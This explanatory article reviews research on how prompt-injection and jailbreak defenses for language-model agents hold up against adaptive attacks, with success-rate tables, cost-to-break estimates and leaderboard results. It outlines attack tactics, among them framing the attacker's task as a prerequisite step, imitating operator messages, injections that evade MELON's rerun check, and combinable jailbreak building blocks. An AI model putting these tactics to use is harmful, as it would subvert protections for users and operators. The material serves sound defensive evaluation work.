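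To reward variety, He and colleagues need to measure it. A language model first describes the strategy behind each successful injection, and software converts each description into a list of numbers. These lists form the columns of a matrix $X$. The software then looks for a small set of basic strategies $V$ that can be combined, in proportions $A$, to reproduce the descriptions:

$$\min_{V,A}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-VA\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_1.$$

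The first term measures how badly the combinations fit, the second penalizes using many basic strategies at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When the attacker writes a new injection, a judge model rates how well the existing basic strategies explain it, and the attacker gets a bonus if the rating is low.

They compared two runs of RL-Hammer, one with the bonus and one without. For each phase of a run, they trained a new defense on that phase's injections and tested it on an attack family held out of that phase. Without the bonus, the injections became more alike, and the held-out attack's ASR rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the bonus, the injections became more varied, and the ASR fell from 50% to 20%. The trends support the theory, but the run with the bonus started with a much higher ASR and finished only five points lower than the other run.

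Besides variety, it helped that He and colleagues trained the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for, so this check depends less on how the attack looks. The table compares the original Qwen3-4B with versions trained on the attack examples, with and without this reasoning. The genetic search is an automated adaptive attack that keeps modifying its injections.

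| Training | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | ASR, genetic search | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Attack examples | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Attack examples and reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Adding the reasoning reduced the ASR much more against the unseen fixed attacks than against the genetic search, which still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases. The full method, RETA, combines the reasoning with varied attacks and rewards the model for resisting the injection while finishing the user's task. It kept the ASR of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two target models. All six attacks were automated, so the result doesn't show how well RETA would resist human attackers, who may think of strategies missing from both the training and the six attacks.

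## What happened when language-model defenses faced attacks designed for them?

Most defenses failed, including all 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested. Other researchers also found that attacks designed for a specific defense succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the difference ranged from less than 10 percentage points to more than 90. A few defenses kept much of their protection.

### How the attacks work

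Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, accepted it for 2026 under the same title. Their attacks all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it writes the next batch. While every attempt is failing, a pass-or-fail score gives the attacker no way to tell which inputs came closest, so in one of the attacks a second language model reads the target's output and rates each attempt from 1 to 10.

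Four kinds of attacker run this loop. The first uses gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, and needs full access to the target model's internals. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defense. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It is given the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions on each case, training makes the attacker more likely to write attacks like its best ones. The scores mostly depend on the probabilities that the target assigns to possible outputs, so this attacker needs more access than an ordinary user has.

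The search attacker keeps a pool of candidate attacks and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite them, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries per case. It receives the target's output and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. The last kind of attacker is a person, who reads what the agent did and tries a different attack.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. They checked every success by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without succeeding. In one case, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This scored well but did not test the defense.

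### Results for the twelve defenses

| Defense | Type and method | ASR, stored attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt: marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt: repeats the user's request after outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt: adds text optimized against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training: redirects internal activity on harmful requests | – | 100% |
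| StruQ | Training: separates instructions from data | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training: rewards ignoring injections | 2% | 96% |
| ProtectAI's detector | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret: checks that a detector model can still repeat a hidden key | almost no missed attacks | bypassed in every case |
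| MELON | Secret: reruns the agent with a different request | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The stored-attack results for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their developers. The others come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack. They tested RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ on other suites and report no results for that attack on these three defenses. The filter results are for agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

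The defenses failed for different reasons. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the agent what the user asked for, but a successful injection could present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first. The reminder then had no effect, because the agent treated the attacker's task as part of the user's request. Attacks on StruQ and similar training-based defenses mostly imitated messages from the system's operator.

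Injections that got past the filters often read like ordinary office notes, with no visible attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless notes. The filters already blocked so much that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector, compared with 74% without a defense.

The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by an injection. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only in the original run. The search attack found this trick quickly when given a description of MELON. Without the description, it still reached a 76% success rate, because some of its injections happened to work only in the original run.

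The attack on Data Sentinel shows that an adaptive test can also produce a misleading attack success rate of zero if it stops too early. At first, the defense blocked everything the reinforcement-learning attacker wrote. Later in training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that got through.

### Did the defenses cause the low scores?

Several defenses in the table were well short of perfect even against the stored attack. It succeeded in 30% of cases against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard, so those two defenses barely helped. PIGuard and MetaSecAlign are better examples of a misleading score because both had stopped nearly all the stored attacks.

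A zero can also come from the model instead of the defense. GPT-5 Mini blocked the stored attack every time with no defense at all, so any defense added to it would also have scored zero. Nasr and colleagues' search attack still succeeded in 75% of cases:

| Defense | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Median queries to succeed, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
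|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 | 14 |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0% | 81% | 81 | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 20 |

Some of these defenses may have helped. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer successful attacks across the 80 cases. But the researchers ran the search only once per case and say its results vary a lot between runs. They also expect more runs would bring the rates for GPT-5 Mini close to those for the other models.

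### People and automated search

More than 500 people took part in the human test, a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges, each combining a model with a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with or without a defense. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defense was present. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, so participants had a reason to keep trying after their first success.

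People collectively solved every challenge, including the 29 combinations of model, defense and task that the search attacker also tried. The search attacker succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favors people, since hundreds of them might try a challenge that the search attacker got one run at. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

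How strong a defense looks in this contest depends on whether the tester counts the share of attacks that succeed or the total number. On one task with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker who gave up after ten attempts would probably have failed against MELON. But across the contest, participants produced 69 successful attacks against it.

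### Would enough computation break any defense?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computation, but they argue that a defense isn't secure in the way that encryption is if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has. This is their answer to the objection that an attacker with unlimited time and computation can break anything, so the failures are little evidence of what real attackers could do.

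But most of the successful attacks needed far less than that. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, half of the successful searches needed no more than 14 queries. The search writes eight candidates at a time, so these succeeded in the first or second batch. Even against the defended versions of GPT-5 Mini, the median was never above 110. These medians leave out cases in which the search never succeeded, but the researchers found that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The reinforcement-learning attacks took much more work because they made up to 160 attempts per case and also retrained the attacker.

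More computation also doesn't help an attacker whose text can't affect the decision it needs to change. Some defenses make the agent plan all its tool calls before it reads any outside material, so it can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. Nasr and colleagues left these defenses out of their tests because an injection was certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. Their 12 defenses therefore don't represent every possible design, and the results mainly concern systems in which a model or filter has to recognize bad text.

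The objection is stronger when it concerns what the attacker knows. A real attacker may not see a filter's confidence score, the model's output probabilities or a paper describing the defense. The study compares attacks with and without knowledge of the defense's design only for MELON, where that knowledge raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 19 percentage points. Attacks without it still succeeded in about three-quarters of cases.

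### Do other studies find the same gap?

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had bypassed eight prompt-injection defenses earlier that year, with success rates consistently above 50%. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested defenses for the company's own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They found that many defenses did well on their static tests but failed after small changes to the attack. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

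For each of seven defenses on AgentDojo, He and colleagues compared the most successful of several stored attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for the stored attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher for the adaptive attacks.

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a language model gets up to 15 rounds to make another model break a rule, such as by revealing a password or approving a paper it should reject. The attacker retains information from earlier rounds, while the defender starts afresh each time. Three models played both roles in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total. Attacks almost never worked in the first round. By the fifteenth, they had worked in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests, depending on the defender, and the rate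 was still rising. The conference abstract gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

The largest test of recent commercial models is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude models. One set of attacks put each request through six fixed transformations, such as ciphers, encodings and role-play templates. In another, a tree search, a language model wrote several versions of the request, kept the most promising and rewrote those, for up to three levels. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

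In Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, protected an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash. It held stored jailbreaks from HarmBench to 8.2%, but an automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo, which rewrites its prompts in response to the defended agent, succeeded in 97.9% of cases. The table puts these results side by side:

| Study | System under attack | ASR, stored or first-round attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
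|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.2% | 97.9% |
| He and colleagues | Average across defenses, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
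| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |

### Adaptation or just more attempts?

The two columns of results often differ in the number of attempts allowed, as well as in whether the attack adapts. A stored probe usually gets one attempt, while the search attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests gets up to 800 and needs only one success. Best-of-N jailbreaking greatly raised success rates without using feedback from failed attempts, so some of the gap between the columns could come from the extra attempts alone.

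In three of their scenarios, Jain and colleagues allowed two attackers 15 attempts per contest but showed only one of them its earlier attempts and the defender's responses. That attacker won 13 of 36 contests and the other won none, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With so few attempts, learning from failures mattered much more than repetition. But the test covered only three scenarios, and an attacker with no record may write much the same thing 15 times, so a more varied attacker might have won some contests without feedback.

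Franco's attempt counts also need adjusting, because each fixed transformation of a request counts as one attempt, and so does a whole tree search, which may send a few dozen prompts. Measured per attempt, tree search was about 50 times as successful against Opus 4.8. But the fixed transformations succeeded only 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Measured per request, tree search was therefore at least eight times as successful, which is still a large difference.

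The same study includes an attack that uses no feedback from the target model. It rewrites each request once, using persuasion techniques such as an appeal to authority. It succeeded in 3.00% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, but in 7.63% against the newer Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% for tree search. Success against Fable 5.1 depended mainly on the kind of attack, and feedback added little. A fixed suite might find this weakness if it included persuasive rewrites, but not if it contained only ciphers and templates.

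Jain and colleagues also tested stored adaptive attacks by resending the exact inputs from 62 successful contests to the model that had originally failed and to the two others. The attacks worked again on the original model in 67.2% of trials, but on the other models in only 11.8%. Transfer also depended on direction, with attacks found against GPT-5.4 working on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks found against Gemini working on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A suite built from successful attacks on one model can therefore look nearly saturated on the next, even though a new search would find other attacks that work.

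### Why the gaps differ so much

The two studies set the attacker different tasks, so a gap of 8 points in one and 94 in the other doesn't mean they disagree. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker write a separate injection for each case. Shi and colleagues mainly study a single injection that can be reused on many users. Their attacker sends a malicious email without knowing the victim's private information or what the victim has been discussing with the assistant. The attacker develops the injection on invented conversations, and the researchers test whether it works on new ones.

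The reusable attack can't have the higher success rate. Let $J_i(p)$ be 1 if injection $p$ works in case $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ cases,

$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(p)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p} J_i(p).$$

The success rate of the best single injection can be much lower than the rate when each case gets its own. If ten cases each have a different weak point, the best single injection could succeed on 10% of them, while tailored injections could succeed on 100%. A low success rate for reusable injections still helps a company with millions of users because it makes mass attacks harder, but it gives little reassurance to someone an attacker has singled out.

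The strength of the attacker matters too. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases, while He and colleagues' six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of only 12.5% against it on Qwen3-4B. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its longest reasoning setting, to write the injections. At least one of He and colleagues' attacks used a 4-billion-parameter model instead. He and colleagues also trained and tested a smaller defended model, and their figure is an average over six attacks, which is lower than the result for the best one.

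The two kinds of attack behind He and colleagues' 20-point gap also ran on different sets of cases. The stored attacks ran on all 420, but the adaptive attacks were expensive and ran on only 40, which the researchers picked because a simple stored attack had already worked on them without a defense. That selection probably makes the adaptive attacks look stronger by comparison. Running the stored attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

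The size of the gap also depends on the target model. Le and colleagues left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of their main comparison on stored attacks because those attacks rarely worked on either model, even with no defense. Two adaptive attacks on HarmBench requests still succeeded against these undefended models 16% to 30% of the time. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same attacks succeeded 50% and 98% of the time. The near-100% results in the literature therefore partly reflect weak underlying models, and developers shouldn't expect the same figure for every system.

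Finally, models that answer less often have fewer chances to fail. In the part of Franco's study that compared all three Claude models, Fable 5 responded to only 56.1% of the prompts, while Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0%. When Franco counted only the tree-search attempts that got a response, the attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate under tree search therefore comes mostly from not responding. This does protect against misuse, but it might also block legitimate users, and Franco didn't measure utility.

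### When the better defense becomes the worse one

If adaptive attacks raised every defense's ASR by a similar amount, developers could still use a stored suite to choose between defenses, even if its absolute scores were too low. But the order often changes. Le and colleagues tested five defenses on DeepSeek V4 Flash, including their own, Self-Evolving Defense (SED):

| Defense | ASR, stored HarmBench attacks | ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | ASR, X-Teaming |
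|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 79.7% | 50.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| SED | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Among the four existing defenses, Llama Guard 3 was the best against stored attacks and the worst against AutoDAN-Turbo. DRIFT was the best against AutoDAN-Turbo and the worst against X-Teaming, another automated attack that adapts to the target's responses. So testing with one adaptive attack instead of a stored suite doesn't reliably rank the defenses either. DRIFT is mainly designed to protect agents from prompt injection, which may explain why it did so little against some jailbreaks.

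PIGuard's results are similarly unstable. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, it had the lowest average ASR of the existing defenses against stored attacks (3.3%) but the highest against adaptive attacks (33.8%). With no defense, the adaptive attacks' ASR was 32.1%. The difference is about four of 240 runs and could easily be chance, but there was no sign that PIGuard helped against these attacks. Nasr and colleagues, however, found PIGuard the most resistant of the four filters they tested.

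A model can also be strong against one kind of attack and weak against another. Jain and colleagues repeated two of their scenarios with more contests. In one, where the model protects a password, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 3. In the other, where the attacker forges a message about reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, Opus never failed and Gemini failed 26 times. Opus's overall failure rate was 7.9% and Gemini's was 16.8%, but these rates wouldn't help a developer who needs a model to keep passwords secret.

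The clearest change in ranking comes from two defenses trained on the same data. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models to treat a prompt the same way whether or not it contained an attack. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with an attacked version. For prompt injection, the clean prompt leaves out the injection. For jailbreaks, it is the harmful request stated plainly, which the model would normally refuse.

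One method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. It trains the model to respond to the attacked prompt with the text that it originally wrote for the clean one, including its written reasoning. The other, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes internally while reading. It minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_{\theta}(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_{0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\right\rVert^{2},$$

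where $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the activations of the original model and the model in training, $\ell$ is a layer, and $t$ is a position in the text. The sum covers only the last few positions, usually about six, where both prompts have the same formatting symbols just before the model starts to respond. The model thus learns to be in the same internal state when it begins its answer, whatever the attacker wrote earlier.

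BCT did better than ACT on stored prompt injections with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On one suite, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Shah and colleagues then trained a small language model to attack each defended system, using the same amount of training for each. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts worked. The success rate was now 57.4% against BCT and 37.0% against ACT, so a developer who had relied on the stored suite would have chosen the weaker defense.

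The adaptive test used a different suite from the one with the 25-point gap, so the four figures don't measure exactly the same task. The two defenses differed by about 22 of 108 cases under adaptive attack, which is too many to explain by the choice of cases. But the researchers report one trained attacker per defense, and another training run might have found better attacks on either.

A further experiment suggests why the two methods behave differently. Shah and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked on an undefended model and copied the reasoning that model wrote before complying. They then inserted this reasoning into the defended models, as if those models had written it, and let them finish. The BCT model often followed it and gave the harmful answer, while the ACT model usually refused. BCT seems to have learned to reason its way to a safe answer, which fails if an attack leads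 the reasoning elsewhere, whereas ACT seems to settle on a refusal before the reasoning starts.

### Robustness that survived

ACT did better still against jailbreaks. The adaptive attacker succeeded almost every time on each of the five undefended models, but Shah and colleagues report that ACT brought its success rate close to zero on three of them. The attacker had the same training in both cases, so the result weakens the idea that a determined attacker always wins. Neither method protected Google's Gemma-4-E4B against adaptive prompt injection, and on Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted injections better than ACT but did much worse at ordinary tasks.

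Jain and colleagues got a partial improvement with much less effort by adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios with a live attacker, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios where the attacker invents an authority, they fell from 23 to 0 out of 90. The paragraph didn't help in the password scenario, where 18 of 45 attacks still succeeded, because there the model reveals the secret while explaining something else and no instructions conflict.

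SED's results are harder to compare with the others because the defense also adapts. After each completed attack, a judge model classifies it as a success or failure, and SED turns each success into a rule for future requests. In Le and colleagues' tests, SED started with no rules and learned them during the benchmark, so its 17.8% ASR against AutoDAN-Turbo includes the attacks it learned from. The protection depends on the judge, because a successful attack that the judge misses produces no rule.

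The attackers in these more encouraging studies were all automated, and some were weak. Shah and colleagues used attacker models with 1.5 billion parameters for prompt injection and 7 billion for jailbreaks, without access to the defended model's internals. Nasr and colleagues did not test ACT or SED against their reinforcement-learning attacker or their human participants.

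## What can be measured once the fixed suite reads zero?

When a model blocks every stored probe, testers can still measure how much effort it takes to break it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 180 openly harmful requests to four leading models, ten times each and without jailbreaks. They recorded no harmful answers, so a fixed suite of these requests would have given all four models a perfect score. They then searched for jailbreaks and found 63 reliable ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

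Cryptographers rate a cipher by its *work factor*, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. AI testers have begun to rate systems in a similar way, by the computation, money and expert time an attack takes. In a few systems, the design can keep the attack success rate at zero however much effort an attacker makes.

### From a pass rate to a curve

Suppose that one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another gives in only on the tenth. If the attacker gets ten attempts, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue for plotting attack success against effort. For a budget of $\lambda$ attempts on each of $N$ requests, they calculate

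$$R(\lambda)=\frac{\text{requests broken within }\lambda\text{ attempts}}{N},\qquad C(\lambda)=\frac{\text{computation spent within }\lambda\text{ attempts}}{N}.$$

The curve shows $R$ against $C$ as $\lambda$ grows. Each attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little computation. Curves are compared by the computation an attack needs to break half of the requests.

Counting arithmetic operations puts very different attacks on one scale. The cheapest attack in the study puts the request into one of eight known templates and needs one response per attempt. GCG, the gradient-based search for suffixes, tests 128 candidate changes at every step. These are some of the results on HarmBench, with up to ten attempts and with computation in trillions of operations:

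| Model | ASR, templates | Computation to break half, templates | ASR, GCG | Computation to break half, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | never |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

GCG needs 20 times as large a budget against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but the templates need only 2.8 times as large a budget. An attacker who can choose will use the templates, so a developer who tested only GCG would greatly overestimate the benefit of a larger model. The extra safety training slightly increased the budget the templates need, but it made GCG more successful. The relevant curve for security shows how well the best attack does at each budget, and testers can plot it only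 for attacks they have tried.

Ten attempts is also a short test, especially for GCG, which researchers often run for hundreds of steps. The "never" in the table means only that GCG hadn't succeeded on half of the requests within ten attempts. A curve that stays at zero has the same weakness as a suite that scores zero, but it does show how many attempts the testers made.

### What to state with the curve

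A curve means little without its threat model, because an attacker who can read a model's internals needs a different amount of effort from one who sees only its answers. The tester also has to say how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as one. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, labels its misuse scores "Chance of a break within one attempt". On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The label is useful because an attacker who keeps trying may do much better.

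Evaluators also need to state what feedback the attacker gets. One of the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested uses a language model to rewrite failed prompts, and this model receives both the target's answer and the judge's verdict. A real attacker sees the answer but has to work out whether it is any good. If the attacker can't tell a correct chemical procedure from a plausible wrong one, the curve may understate the target's robustness.

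The stopping rule covers both success and giving up. Giving up too early can produce a false zero, as the slow attack on Data Sentinel showed. Stopping at the first success can inflate the success rate when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will record a false success for about 18% of requests after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. The curve can therefore rise even when every answer is harmless.

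Even an attack correctly recorded as successful may do little harm. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to provide one in July 2026 by estimating what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each model.

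Timm and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, assembled attacks from 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps for the model to fill in. Another 21 support the request, such as with a persona or an appeal to authority, 17 change its form, such as by encoding it, and 6 are follow-up messages. Each attack uses one block that carries the request, any number of supporting blocks, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Most blocks came from papers, code repositories and online communities, but the researchers wrote new versions because they expected developers to have blocked the exact public wording.

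The tested attacks were 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They had to work on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In half of the requests, the harmful purpose is explicit. The other half are for technical details chosen because they have little legitimate use, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

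Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for a given model and domain if it worked on at least 4. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least half. They then ran these attacks on all 72 requests and counted a jailbreak as universal in that domain if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

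GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer helped with the harmful request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack had to pass all three tests to count as successful. Compared with human labels, this judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If those rates held for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The counts below are therefore probably too low.

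| Model | Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

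The plain requests didn't distinguish Gemini from GPT-5.6 Sol, since each model answered one, but the search did. In Grok and in Gemini, random attacks exposed nearly the same weaknesses as expert attacks. The expert mostly made better use of those weaknesses.

The judge's accuracy on the strongest models is harder to assess. The human check included 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review, none counted as a successful jailbreak. The sample therefore can't show how often the judge would miss one.

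### What do the prices mean?

The $58 figure is the spending on the random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. Each worked in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

An average price also treats ten slight variations on one trick as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85% fairly reliably. The estimated cost is

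$$\bar c\times\left[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\times D,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the short test, $n$ is the number of combinations, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests. The factor $D$ is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and larger if they are near-duplicates.

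On this estimate, Grok costs $102 to $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini $307 to $581. Neither had a universal jailbreak in biology. Without the short test, the ranges rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting tried, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in the announcement, at an average of $24, but on the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four that broke.

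When a search finds nothing, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost goes to infinity. The researchers therefore use the rule of three and replace the sum with 3, which means an attacker would need to try more than 300 combinations on average. This gives the same minimum cost, $14,200, for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok on biology, so the figure can't be used to rank them.

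A price found with one toolkit is an upper limit on the cheapest attack. If $C_m$ is the expected cost of method $m$, then

$$\min_m C_m \le C_{\text{toolkit}},$$

because an attacker can always use the toolkit, but may know something cheaper. The expert's results show how much cheaper. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The $58 does leave out the work of building the toolkit, so it is an upper limit only for someone who already has it or can build one cheaply.

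When one method finds nothing, attacks using that method are probably expensive, but another method could still cost $50. The result therefore sets no lower limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target's answers, although they say these can work especially well on robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. Franco's tree search, which does learn from the answers, had succeeded in about 5% of its attempts on Claude Fable 5. This is consistent with the leaderboard, which counts only methods that work on three-quarters of a domain's requests, but it shows that the model can still be broken on particular requests.

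FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, under which no known or easily found combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of weak safeguards, since other companies' models already resist the same attacks, but passing is only weak evidence that a model's safeguards are strong. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so four of the seven models tested already had perfect scores when the leaderboard opened. The leaderboard can show whether Google and SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, are catching up, but FAR.AI would need stronger attacks to tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's next model is an improvement.

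### Expert hours

Some attacks need a person's judgment more than they need computation. For these, testers can count how long skilled people work before they succeed.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported how long testers at the UK AI Security Institute took to jailbreak leading models. They broke every leading model they tried, so a success rate would have been 100% throughout. But a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time a jailbreak takes can therefore show progress even when every system eventually fails.

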